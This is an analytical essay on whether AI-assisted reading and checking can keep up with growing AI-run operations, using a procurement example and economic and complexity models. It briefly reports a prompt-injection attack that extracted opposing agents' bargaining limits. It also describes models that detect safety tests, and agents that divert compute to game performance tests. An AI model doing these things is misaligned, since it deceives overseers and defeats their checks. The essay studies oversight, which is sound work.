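# Whether AI-assisted comprehension keeps pace with the complexity of AI-run operations

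## What is claimed, and what would count as understanding

AI-assisted comprehension is the understanding of an operation that people gain by using AI to read, summarise, search or test its records. It matters mainly to overseers, meaning anyone whose job is to know what an operation is doing, such as managers, auditors, regulators, courts and legislatures. Companies and public bodies have begun to hand work to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as browsers, code or payment accounts. In an AI-run operation, the agents decide and act without a person approving each step. AI therefore gives overseers more to understand but also makes the records easier to read, and people disagree about which effect is stronger.

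Purchasing is a convenient example because machines already do much of it. Activant Capital's *Agentic Procurement* (2026), an investment firm's paper, dates machine buying between companies to the 1990s, when firms began sending each other orders through electronic data interchange. Newer systems also negotiate, but people still make some of the decisions, so purchasing is not yet fully AI-run. According to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's logistics centre (MIT CTL), semi-autonomous systems accept pre-approved clauses and adjust prices within set limits. At the shipping company Maersk, the AI got better prices after more rounds with a given supplier, though a human expert approves the final agreement. Romano's *From Automation to Autonomy* (2026) likewise reports that procurement staff still decide supplier awards and high-value exceptions.

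A hypothetical manufacturer has removed even the last human approval. Its agent buys packaging for twelve plants, deals mostly with suppliers' agents, and closes four thousand small contracts a week. Over one quarter, the price of cardboard rises 9% at one plant and stays flat at the others. The purchasing director can find out what happened by adding up the contracts, but finding out why is harder. A nearby mill may have closed. Someone may have changed a stock target, so that the agent accepted higher prices for faster delivery. Or a supplier's agent may have found out the most that the buyer's agent would pay. There is some precedent for this last explanation. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* describes a contest in which an agent called Inject+Voss used prompt injection (instructions hidden in its messages) to get opposing agents to reveal their private positions.

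The director also needs to know what would have happened otherwise, such as whether another supplier would have charged less, to decide what to change. The director needs this answer before the next round of contracts. Comprehension is the ability to explain all of this correctly and in time to act on it. Opacity is whatever part of the operation overseers cannot explain to the standard they need. That standard varies with the overseer. A competition authority looking at the same contracts would care much less about the stock target and much more about whether the suppliers' agents had all settled on one price.

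### Three positions

The pessimistic claim is that AI-run operations will become too complex for people to understand. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state little by little, as AI replaces them in each. They write that close oversight may not prevent this, because AI labour will probably be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". They add that an AI-driven economy might be too complex for people to understand, and so to regulate effectively, and that any review of automated government decisions may depend on more AI.

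They cite Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) for the sentence about oversight, but his argument is narrower than theirs. He starts from the fact that machine learning is good at reaching goals that someone can measure quickly. People therefore set measurable stand-ins for what they care about, such as profit in place of value to consumers, or reported crimes in place of actual crime. Under strong optimisation, the stand-ins stop matching what people care about. For a while people notice and repair them. As the system grows more complex, the repair becomes too hard for human reasoning and needs machine trial and error, which again pursues something easy to measure. The post's second half describes a similar loop. Suppressing AI systems that seek influence requires knowing more than they do. Once those systems out-think people, the policing must be automated too, and it is then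 open to the same corruption.

Christiano offers this as what goes wrong "if we fail to solve intent alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. In the comments under the post, he says his median outcome is that people solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. The post emphasises optimisation pressure much more than quantity or speed, which Kulveit and colleagues put first. They deliberately drop the condition that intent alignment fails, since they hold that aligning individual systems is not sufficient. But their claim about oversight then rests on a general expectation about scale, hedged with "may" and "likely", and they don't estimate how fast complexity or the ability to understand it is growing. Other work argues for the idea even less. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mentions only in passing that AI might make the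 world too complex for people to understand and shape, and calls this a form of disempowerment.

Optimists claim that AI-assisted analysis can keep up with the growing complexity of operations. They argue that pessimists assume the reader's abilities stay fixed while the amount to read grows. The purchasing director is no longer limited to an audit team and a sample of contracts, because an AI can go through every message in a quarter's negotiations and answer questions about them. Carl Shulman, replying under *What failure looks like*, thought Christiano's slow drift was unstable because people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse much of the damage. He added that if they had already lost the power to reverse it, the drift would continue to near-total loss of control. Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age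 of AI*, takes a middle position, describing AI as both a cause of overload and a potential remedy through filters and summaries. Lahlou warns that these tools can themselves be biased or manipulative, and the proposal is not evidence that they reduce overload in practice.

The two camps disagree partly about what counts as comprehension. Kulveit and colleagues count it as a loss when review depends on more AI, while the optimists see that dependence as the solution. By the definition above, an overseer who relies on an AI reader does comprehend, provided the resulting account is correct, just as people already understand their tax position through accountants. The optimists still need to show how the overseer can know that the reader is right, and Christiano's second loop is a reason to think this could get harder as the readers improve.

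A third view is that comprehension was never the safeguard. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among separate people, and that no central board could gather it. Prices coordinate these people instead. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, users economise, and the effect spreads to tin's substitutes and then to their substitutes, while almost nobody knows what started it. The same response is needed whether the cause is a new use for tin or the loss of a source of supply, and Hayek thought it very significant that the cause does not matter. He added that months of investigation could not identify the tens of thousands of people who respond.

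Hayek was attacking central planning, but his argument extends naturally enough to AI. If markets of people have always worked without anyone seeing the whole, markets of AI agents might too, and the director would only need to notice that the cardboard is expensive and buy it elsewhere.

Acting on prices without knowing their causes works better for traders than for overseers. A buyer of tin can ignore why the price rose, but a competition authority can't, because a closed mine and a cartel both raise the price and only the cartel breaks the law. Hayek's market was also made up of people. He says it acts as one market because their "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap", and he would leave decisions to the "man on the spot" who knows about the idle machine or the surplus stock. Each person understood their own part, and an investigator could question them, though the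 2008 crisis showed that even this was no guarantee. If an AI agent replaces that person, the local knowledge may exist only in an agent log, the stored record of its messages, reasoning and actions, which nobody has read. The log could be better evidence than a person's memory, but using it again depends on having the resources to analyse it.

Part of the third position still holds. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding its internal architecture. Limiting a system or switching it off takes little understanding, but judging whether a decision was justified, or contesting it, takes much more.

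### Where the opacity comes from

AI reading helps with volume. Each of the four thousand weekly contracts might take a person ten minutes to follow, or more than 650 hours a week in total. An AI can read all of them instead of a sample. It will make mistakes, but the optimists' case is strongest on volume.

Agents can conclude a chain of deals in seconds, so even an excellent account the next morning explains a loss that has already happened. Faster AI-assisted reading shortens the wait, which helps when the same fault would recur, but a person still can't follow a loop that completes faster than anyone can read a sentence. For such loops, the overseer has to set limits in advance or let another machine intervene.

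Interaction between systems adds another difficulty. Two agents may each follow sensible rules while together they drift towards a high price, so that neither agent's record contains the cause. The buyer's log covers half the exchange, and the supplier keeps the reasoning behind the other half. Both logs together show what each agent did, but finding out what would have happened otherwise may require rerunning the exchange with one thing changed. The number of possible pairs also grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

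Strategic obscurity is complexity that someone adds on purpose because they benefit from being hard to understand. A supplier might break one price into thirty surcharges. An AI reader could easily recombine them, but the supplier has AI too, and can write three thousand surcharges or word the terms to mislead the reader. Prompt injection that works on a negotiating agent could also work on an auditing agent, since both read text that an opponent wrote. AI-assisted reading therefore helps only if AI reduces the effort of seeing through obscurity faster than it reduces the effort of producing it, and there is no general reason to expect that.

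Rost classifies opacity differently, by whether disclosure would remove it. The types come from a comparison of six arrangements. Five govern AI, and the sixth is nuclear inspection, which people propose as a model for governing AI.

| Type of opacity | Rost's example | Does disclosure cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Sentencing software protected as a trade secret | Yes |
| Complexity | More than 1,250 authorised AI medical devices under one US regulator | Partly |
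| Regulatory | EU legal duties rewritten as technical standards | Partly |
| Epistemic | Nuclear-style inspection applied to AI capabilities, which nobody can count | No |
| Adversarial | Models that detect a safety test and change their behaviour | No |
| Self-referential | AI laboratories that write, run and interpret their own safety commitments | No |

Volume falls under complexity opacity. Regulators respond to it with triage and delegation, which, as Rost says, leave some material unreviewed; an inexpensive reader could go through that material. Strategic obscurity falls under two rows. Hiding a record is proprietary opacity, which reading cannot fix until someone compels disclosure, while adapting to the reader is adversarial opacity, which persists after disclosure. Self-referential opacity closely resembles the situation of a director who buys the explaining AI from the company that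 sold the purchasing agent. Speed has no row of its own. The scheme is more useful as vocabulary than as a finding, because one analyst rated six cases, and Rost concedes that the pattern across them could reflect weak institutions as easily as capable AI.

### Comprehension and verification

Verification means checking that a particular output is right. Purchasing departments commonly use the three-way match, which releases payment when the order, the delivery record and the invoice agree. Software can do this for every contract. All of the cardboard contracts could pass without the director knowing why the price rose. Comprehension is also possible without verification, since someone can understand a price rise without having checked any invoices.

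How much people can verify depends on whether they have something to check against. Nuclear inspectors count centrifuges and measure isotopic ratios, and Rost observes that they need not be as capable as the people they inspect. AI capabilities cannot be counted this way, because a test can show that a model is able to do something but not that it is unable. Similarly, deliveries of cardboard are much easier to count than shifts in an agent's bargaining strategy.

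Evidence about verification is easy to mistake for evidence about comprehension. A tool that catches nearly every wrong invoice may be worth many times its price even if it gives the director no information about causes. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a right to an explanation, which is closer to comprehension, though Rost notes that the right's scope and enforceability remain unclear. Comprehension also depends on verification when an AI explains the price rise to the director, because someone has to verify that explanation. She can check the contracts it cites, or rerun the agent with the old stock target and see whether the rise disappears.

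### A comparison of growth rates

Overseers never understood everything, so the dispute is about which way things are moving. Let N be the number of decisions an operation makes in a year, s the share of them that someone needs explained, c the cost of one adequate explanation, and B the overseer's yearly budget. The budget then covers this fraction of the explanations needed:

B / (s × N × c)

If the budget and s stay fixed, comprehension keeps pace only when c falls as fast as N rises. With ten times as many decisions, each explanation must use a tenth as much of the budget. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu have built a fuller, related model.

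The three positions make claims about different variables. Kulveit and colleagues expect N to grow uncontrollably. The optimists expect c to fall sharply. Hayek's followers would say that s is small, since most decisions never needed explaining to anyone. Interaction and strategic obscurity are problems for the optimists because both raise c, and interaction may raise it precisely as N grows. Speed is a separate problem that the formula does not capture, because an explanation can require little effort and still come too late.

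The economic metrics that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the scale of unsupervised AI spending, measure how much work has passed to machines. That amount could rise steeply without any loss of comprehension. Three other quantities relate directly to comprehension and can be observed, at least in principle.

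Time to explanation is the time between an event and an adequate account of its cause. In the cardboard example, it would run from the price rise to the day the director has an account that holds up when checked. The measure is most informative when compared with the deadline for acting, which here is the next round of contracts. Events that nobody ever explains have to stay in the statistics as open cases, because an average that leaves them out will make the overseer look better than they are.

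Measuring the share of decisions that can be explained on request requires a random sample, because an operator who picks the examples will pick decisions with good explanations. Someone with access to the records then scores the explanations, including what they imply would have happened otherwise.

The cost of an explanation relative to volume compares what overseers spend on explanations with the number or value of the decisions made. It can fall because explanations become cheaper to read, but also because overseers stop asking for them or accept worse ones. The measure is therefore informative only while the standard for an adequate explanation stays the same.

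Keeping that standard fixed will be difficult. *What failure looks like* gives persuading someone as an example of an easily measured goal that stands in for a harder one, helping them find out what is true. An AI trained to satisfy whoever scores its explanations would improve at persuasion first, and the measured share of explained decisions would rise whether or not the scorer understood more. The scorer needs evidence besides her own satisfaction, such as an agent she can rerun or a prediction about next quarter's cardboard price that could turn out wrong.

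## Economic models of doing work and checking it

Whether the cost of explanations can fall as fast as the number of decisions rises depends on what drives each trend. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models a closely related comparison, between the cost of having an AI agent do a task and the cost of having a person check the result. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) The paper concludes that the cost of doing tasks falls much faster than the cost of checking them, so a growing share of the economy runs on work that nobody has checked. The argument is theoretical, and its curves are illustrative rather than estimated from data. Catalini and colleagues still list it as a working paper.

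They deliberately chose to model verification rather than comprehension. A manager who can judge one agent's output well still can't judge a hundred agents at once, so they think time will limit her before understanding does. They also think people can safely use things they don't understand as long as they can check the results, as with a mathematical proof that an AI found. In the purchasing director's case, the model covers whether she can tell good contracts from bad ones. It covers whether she understands why cardboard got more expensive only where she needs the reason to judge a contract.

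### Two costs and a gap

The model lines up every task in the economy between 0 and 1 and gives each task i two costs. The cost to automate it is

c_A(i) = H_i / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

H_i is the difficulty of the task, in the sense of how much someone would have to measure in order to solve it. K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge, and K_IP is knowledge that a firm keeps to itself, such as its logs of unusual cases. Doubling the computing power halves the cost of automating every task. The cost to verify is

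c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) / S_nm

Here w is the expert's wage, which can depend on her experience, S_nm. The feedback latency, t_fb(i), is the time until the true outcome is known. It is milliseconds for a programming error that the compiler catches and years for a venture capital investment. The wait adds to the cost even when the review takes only an hour, because whoever approved the result stays responsible until the outcome is known. Experience reduces the cost because an experienced person can often judge a result without waiting.

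Two thresholds turn these costs into shares. Agents can do a task affordably when c_A is below the wage w, and the share of such tasks is m_A. People can check a task affordably when c_H is below B, and the share of those is m_H. (B here is the most that anyone will pay to check one task, and not the overseer's yearly budget.) The verifiable share, s_v, is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. The measurability gap is

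Δm = m_A − m_H

Suppose an economy has ten equal tasks. At first, agents can do four of them, and people can check six, including three of the four that agents can do. Later, agents can do nine, and people can still check six, including five of those nine. In the end, agents can do all ten.

| | At first | Later | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can do (m_A) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| People can check (m_H) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
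| Both: verifiable share (s_v) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Measurability gap (m_A − m_H) | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Automated but unchecked (m_A − s_v) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Unchecked, as a share of automated tasks | 25% | 44% | 40% |

From the first column to the second, checked automated work grows from three tasks to five, while unchecked work grows from one to four. The comparison can therefore support both optimistic and pessimistic views, each with good reason.

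The gap measures neither. It starts negative even though agents already do one task that nobody can check, because people can check three tasks that agents can't do, and those three offset the dangerous one in the subtraction. Between the last two columns the gap widens again while unchecked work stays the same, since people can check the tenth task. Catalini and colleagues concede that the gap can be negative and that m_A − s_v drives the risk. They keep the gap as a pressure gauge because the two measures are equal once agents can do everything.

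A similar problem affects their formula for the harm that unchecked agents do:

X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

L_a is the amount of agent labour, and τ, between 0 and 1, is how closely agents follow what people intend. With s_v as defined above, 1 − s_v falls from 0.7 to 0.5 between the first two columns, so the harm from each unit of agent labour would shrink while unchecked work quadruples. The authors therefore reinterpret s_v in this formula as a share of the work that agents actually do, so the unchecked share rises from 25% to 44%. The choice of denominator reverses the trend, so anyone estimating the model from data would have to choose it carefully.

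*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) instead defines the gap as the verification that an agent's delegated authority requires minus the verification capacity the institution has kept, with a floor of zero so that the gap is never negative. This definition fits an overseer's problem better, though both quantities are harder to count than tasks.

### Why they expect the gap to widen

Most of the widening comes from computing power. In the simplified version of the model, the share of tasks that agents can do, m_A, equals w × K_C until it reaches 1, so it rises linearly with compute. Experts speed this up in the course of their work, because each time they correct an agent or reject a draft, they create training data that makes the next task of that kind cheaper to automate. The authors call this the codifier's curse.

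Meanwhile the supply of people who can check may shrink. Junior staff learn judgment by doing routine work, and agents are taking over the routine work. In the simplified model, experience changes at the rate

T_m + T_sim − d × S_nm

where T_m is time spent on ordinary work, T_sim is time spent on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience goes out of date. Experience settles at (T_m + T_sim) / d. If practice of both kinds falls by half, experience eventually falls by half too, and at a constant wage every check costs twice as much. The authors call this the missing junior loop, and their remedy is to have juniors practise on realistic simulations.

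They cite as evidence a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. That supports the first link, that firms hire fewer juniors. It doesn't yet show that the people checking AI have become worse at it, and the model implies that this would take a long time. If experience goes out of date at 5% a year, the stock of experience takes about fourteen years to move halfway to its new level. Nearly all of the widening predicted for the next few years therefore has to come from cheaper automation.

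The paper's other argument about experts fits badly with this one. The argument is that pay may rise faster than experience, so that the best checkers cost more per check even though they are quicker. The paper sets the wage proportional to S_nm^ζ, with ζ greater than 1, which makes the cost of a check proportional to S_nm^(ζ − 1). A loss of experience then makes checking cheaper. With ζ at 1.5, reducing experience to a quarter of its level would halve the cost of a check. The proof that lost training makes checking more expensive holds the wage fixed. Both things could happen in reality, for example if the few remaining experts could charge more because they were scarce, but the formula can't represent that because it ties pay to experience alone.

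### How much of the result is in the assumptions

Compute appears in the formula for doing a task but not in the formula for checking it. If compute grows without limit and nothing else changes, agents can eventually do every task, while humans can check no more than before. The proof is short, and almost any objection to the result would be to the decision to leave compute out of c_H.

The way the paper classifies work also supports this conclusion. Once a check can run automatically, as a software unit test does, the paper counts it as execution rather than verification. Verification then includes only what machines can't yet check, so it is no surprise that machines don't help much with it. An auditor would probably still call the automated check verification, and say that it now takes a second instead of an afternoon.

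The authors do let technology reduce the cost of checking elsewhere in the paper. Observability tools record what agents do and condense it into something an expert can follow. Examples in the paper include audited traces of an agent's actions, registries of past incidents and continuous monitoring. In the model, such tools shorten the feedback latency or let an expert check more per hour. The authors prove that the share of checkable tasks then rises or stays the same, and that the gap narrows or stays the same. MIT Sloan's article on the paper similarly advises investing in tools that monitor outputs and bring people back in when needed.

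So the gap widens only if tools improve too slowly. The model has an equation for how experience changes over time but none for how feedback latency changes. If better tools halved the latency each time compute doubled, the two costs would fall together, and the authors give no evidence on which is falling faster. In the introduction they claim to demonstrate a "structurally widening" gap, which is more than the proof supports. Later they say the outcome depends on whether verification can keep pace with deployment, which seems right.

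It takes ten years to learn the result of a ten-year investment, and a monitoring tool can offer only early signs. But the director can judge most of the cardboard contracts within weeks, once the boxes arrive and there are prices to compare.

The cost to verify also doesn't account for volume. The shares m_A and m_H count kinds of task, so they are the same for four thousand contracts of one kind as for four million. The authors argue separately, in words, that experts' limited hours make rationing and sampling inevitable.

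### When the checker is also an AI

A firm that finds human checking too expensive can have another AI do it. The authors represent this by replacing the cost to verify with the smaller of two numbers:

min(w × t_fb(i) / S_nm, ξ / K_C)

where ξ is the computation that one check requires. Compute now lowers both costs, and with enough of it every task looks checkable. The gap closes, at least on paper.

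Catalini and colleagues call this an illusion. If the agent and its checker share a design or training data, they probably share blind spots, so the checker is likely to miss the agent's errors. Catalini and colleagues model these shared blind spots with a penalty, κ_corr, that multiplies the rate at which agents drift from what people intend. They assume κ_corr is much greater than 1 but do not estimate it.

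Shared blind spots weaken a check, but a weak check can still be better than none. Suppose that 80 of the director's four thousand weekly contracts are faulty. A checker whose errors are independent of the purchasing agent's might miss 10% of the faulty contracts and let 8 through. One that shares the agent's blind spots might miss 60% and let 48 through, which is still fewer than 80. The check does harm if the firm doubles the number of contracts because the results look clean. Then 96 faulty contracts get through every week, and the director believes they have all been checked.

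Another problem with the penalty is that agents in the model drift at a rate proportional to the gap, so the penalty would have no effect if machine checking really closed the gap. The argument works only if a true gap remains after the measured one closes. That may well happen, but the model has no separate equation for the true gap, and a skeptic of AI checking has to measure it by experiment.

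The paper's practical advice is milder than its phrase "the illusion of AI-led verification". It advises firms to keep the checker independent of the agent, use models of different lineages, and have people deliberately attack the system. Its main remedies also include AI that extends an expert's own ability to check. This is supposed to differ from AI checking AI because the expert still reaches the verdict. In practice the difference can be small, since an expert who works from a condensed log depends on an AI's judgment of what to leave out. If the tool drops the message in which a supplier's agent extracted the buyer's top price, the director's experience won't help her notice the leak.

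### What firms and workers do when checking is expensive

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate work without checking it. Each firm gets the savings from automation but bears only part of the damage when something fails, so it checks less than would be good for everyone. Firms are willing to spend more on checks if they are liable for the damage.

Firms might also hold back. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) considers companies that could assemble services from many suppliers' agents instead of buying from one integrated provider. It proposes that agents make assembly cheaper but lead to less adoption where buyers can't cheaply confirm that the work is good enough to stand behind. Expensive checking would then limit the amount of unchecked work. If the only obstacle was a lack of investment in evaluation tools, the effect should fade as those tools improve. Both responses are plausible,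 and the choice probably depends on whether the firm or somebody else would pay for a failure.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models how prices can partly restrain AI agents from doing unauthorised work. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, and each agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without delivering the intended software. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. When agents divert more capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then earns more profit, which gives agents a reason to shift capacity back to it. This restraint weakens if diversion also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss, because the loss reduces profits but not the agents' scores. The economy can then settle at either a low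 or a high level of diversion.

Pinter also finds that more checking doesn't always make people better off. When every firm checks more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the gain. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can still help. These results assume an agent that cares about its firm's profit. They also leave the owner no better informed, because prices would limit diversion without anyone seeing how much there was. This is Hayek's argument again, and it has the same weakness for an overseer who has to explain what happened. Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible values, and their central answers imply little diversion. Pinter presents this as a way of making assumptions explicit, and it shouldn't count as a measurement.

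Checking can also stop suddenly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how thoroughly to check the result. Small changes in ability can flip the worker's best choice from checked to unchecked delegation. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches every error, while an undetected error loses the worker a hundred minutes. Checking saves time on average as long as the AI is wrong more than 5% of the time. If the AI's error rate falls from 6% to 4%, the worker reasonably stops checking, and the share of tasks with an undetected error rises from zero to 4%.

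*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) applies a similar rule to whole fields. In its model, people keep checking as long as their ability to tell good work from bad, multiplied by the difference in quality between the two, exceeds the effort of checking. One of its examples is ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, where at least 50 of 300 examined submissions contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. This is good evidence that people skip checks, but weaker evidence that checks can't scale, because looking up whether a cited paper exists is about the easiest part of a review to automate.

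The other example is cURL, an open-source software project that paid for reports of security flaws. About 20% of the reports in 2025 were AI-generated, the share of all reports that were valid fell to roughly 5%, and the maintainer considered dropping the payments. AI added to a filtering problem that was already severe, because even if every AI-generated report was invalid, about three quarters of all submissions must have been invalid reports that AI did not generate.

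*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) comes closest to directly predicting how human effort grows with the size of a job. For routine work with automatic tests, effort stays roughly constant however large the job is. For novel work, effort grows in proportion to the job, and tests only reduce the proportion, because a test can reject a wrong answer without showing the right one. If a tenth of a job is new and testing lets the agent resolve 40% of that by itself, people handle 6% of the job, but doubling the job still doubles their hours. Routine work without automatic tests, such as writing standard reports, also takes human effort in proportion to its size, because someone has to review each report. An overseer has the most room to reduce effort in this last case.

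### Checking a sample

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) gives the plainest version of the pessimistic view on volume. It argues that a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers, while a better verifier still has to check them one at a time. *NOVA* (2026) gives the corresponding arithmetic for AI systems that search for new knowledge. If a candidate discovery costs $1 to generate and $99 to check, $10,000 pays for 100 candidates. If generation were free, the same money would pay for only one more. This holds when the system checks every candidate. When it checks only some, *NOVA* gives no general rule for dividing the money between generating and checking, because the best division depends on how well the system picks which candidates to check.

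Overseers often don't need to check everything. To learn how often an operation goes wrong, they can check a random sample. If the true error rate is about 1% and they want to know it to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, the sample they need is

1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,520 decisions

The formula doesn't include the size of the operation, which makes almost no difference when the operation is large. Checking about 1,500 decisions is enough whether there are a million or a billion, and at ten minutes each that takes around 250 hours. In the earlier formula, s × N stays fixed as N grows, so the budget doesn't have to grow and c doesn't have to fall. Sampling loses very little accuracy in estimating an error rate, although Catalini and colleagues treat it as a fallback that a shortage of experts forces on firms. An overseer can also ask for an explanation of each sampled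 decision, and so measure comprehension as well as accuracy. Auditing a rule that many decisions share can make the same effort cover more of them.

Checking still takes more work as an operation gets more varied or changes faster. A separate estimate for each of the manufacturer's twelve plants requires checking about 18,000 decisions, and a new company-wide estimate every week requires checking about 79,000 a year. Sampling also doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes, so a sample of ten-year investments takes ten years to score.

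An overseer who has to approve one particular thing learns much less from a sample. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model a reviewer who checks a few of the claims in an AI-generated document and then decides whether to publish it. If the number of checks is fixed, a pass is weaker evidence that a document is clean when the document is longer, especially when errors are rare. Suppose that half of all documents are clean, the other half contain one false claim each, and the reviewer checks ten claims at random. If a document with 20 claims passes, the chance that it is clean rises from 50% to 67%. With 200 claims it rises only to 51%, and reaching 67% would take 100 checks, so in this example the number of checks has to grow in proportion to the document's length.

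Rare faults are even harder to detect. An overseer has to examine about 3 million decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a fault that occurs once in a million decisions. If an operation makes a million decisions a year, the overseer would have to keep and read every record for three years. If people took ten minutes to read each record, they would need 500,000 hours.

AI-assisted reading could greatly reduce the work for people. If an AI reads all 3 million records and wrongly flags one good decision in a thousand, it raises about 3,000 false alarms along with the three or so real faults. People can go through those in roughly 500 hours. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) analyses systems that use quick screening to select a few cases for more intensive checks, and derives limits that apply to any such system with a fixed capacity for checking. In practice the main uncertainty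 is whether the AI recognises the fault. If it recognises only half the cases, the overseer needs 6 million records instead of 3 million. She can test the AI by planting known faults, but only of kinds that somebody has already thought of.

The people who review the alarms also have to stay alert. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that automated monitors send difficult cases to a named person who keeps the final say, and warns that shallow review becomes the rational choice when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. They feel remote to someone who has dismissed a thousand false alarms in a row. Nearly all of the book's evidence on human oversight predates agents that work for long stretches on their own, so it is still uncertain how well reviewers cope with such agents.

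Sampling single decisions works worst when a fault arises from a combination of decisions. Suppose two of the manufacturer's contracts are each harmless but together commit it to buying the same cardboard twice. A random sample of 1,500 decisions from a million has about a 1 in 440,000 chance of including both contracts, and the reviewer would still have to notice that they are related. The sample is even less likely to include every decision involved in a fault that spans three or more, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of decisions. An auditor can instead sample whole episodes, such as everything that passed between the purchasing agent and one supplier in a month. But she has to decide in advance where an episode begins and ends, and she will miss a fault that involves two suppliers.

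## Mathematical limits on analysis and deliberate obscurity

A fault that involves two suppliers lies in a pair of agents. A thousand agents make 499,500 possible pairs and two thousand make 1,999,000, so doubling the agents roughly quadruples the pairs. Even if an overseer's resources doubled too, she would have to understand each pair with about half the resources to keep up.

In his classic reply, *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon argued that most complex systems consist of parts with strong internal links and weak links to each other. Over short periods each part behaves almost independently, and over long periods it depends on the others only in aggregate. If the thousand agents work in 50 teams of 20, an overseer has to understand 9,500 pairs of agents within teams and 1,225 pairs of teams. The total of 10,725 is about 2% of the original number. With two thousand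 agents in a hundred teams, the total is 23,950, a little more than double.

Simon explained why he expected modules with a parable about two watchmakers, each building watches of a thousand parts. One has to start again whenever a customer interrupts him, while the other builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts and loses only the one he is working on. Simon estimated that, with a 1% chance of interruption at each part, the first would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. He concluded that systems that evolve step by step should be modular. He also conceded that complex systems without this structure might exist and largely escape our understanding, so the systems people have managed to study may be a biased sample.

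The parable applies less well to software, since an operator can save an agent's work at every step. Human organisations are also modular because talking takes time and people can deal with only so many colleagues. Agents can message each other with almost no time or effort, so AI-run operations would probably stay modular only where somebody limits which agents may contact each other, what they may send and which budgets they share. The manufacturer's twelve plants are separate modules if each has its own agent, budget and suppliers. They stop being separate once a supplier discounts their combined volume, because an order at one plant then changes the price at the other eleven. Agents built on the same model can also make the same mistake on the same day without communicating, and a map of their communications won't show that link.

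### Bad loans in a public list

Simon's argument is about systems that nobody arranged to mislead an observer. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, consider a seller who arranges his products to mislead buyers. He sells collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities that pool many loans and pay investors out of the repayments. He knows which loans are bad, but the buyers don't.

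The loans come in N classes, such as loans to similar borrowers in one state. Every loan in a "lemon" class defaults, while each loan in a good class defaults with probability 1/2, an unrealistic figure that keeps the mathematics simple. Buyers know that between 0 and 2n of the classes are lemons, but not which ones. The seller packs the loans into M products, each holding D loans from different classes. In the simplest version, a product pays a fixed sum unless defaults pass a threshold, in which case it pays nothing.

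A product with 10,000 loans and no lemons will have about 5,000 defaults, with a standard deviation of 50. If the threshold is 5,150 defaults, the product fails about once in 740 times. If the seller puts 600 lemons into it, expected defaults rise to 5,300 and the product fails about 99.9% of the time, although only 6% of its loans have changed. The authors call this a booby trap, and the seller sets it in some of the products. The remaining products get slightly fewer lemons than buyers expect, but buyers gain very little from this because those products were already almost certain to pay.

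The authors measure the damage by the lemon cost, which is the expected payment with no lemons minus the expected payment with 2n lemon classes placed as harmfully as possible. The table applies their formulas, without constants or logarithmic factors, to a case with four times as many classes as products and 10,000 loans in each product. The last row uses sizes the authors chose separately.

| What the seller offers | Lemon cost if buyers can rule out a trap | Lemon cost if they can't |
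|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | n | n |
| All-or-nothing CDOs | 0.04n | 2n |
| CDOs whose payment shrinks gradually | 0.0004n | 0.02n |
| An all-or-nothing CDO made of CDOs | Close to 0 | About N/4 |

Pooling protects buyers well if they can rule out a trap. If they can't, all-or-nothing CDOs are worse than buying the loans directly, and in the last row buyers lose nearly everything they were promised. In the third row, a gradual payment makes the same kind of trap about a hundred times less harmful.

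Secrecy about the products plays no part in this. Buyers see the complete list of which classes went into which product. They can draw it as a graph, with a dot for every class, a dot for every product, and a line wherever a product contains a loan from a class. A trap is a group of products and a group of classes with more lines between them than chance would produce. Finding it is a version of the densest-subgraph problem. The authors assume that, for a certain range of sizes, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell a random graph from one with such a dense patch planted in it. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.)

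The seller has to keep the trap sparse enough to escape known detection methods, such as counting how many classes two products share. Better detection would force him to plant smaller traps, and Arora and colleagues accept that any better algorithm would reduce their loss estimates.

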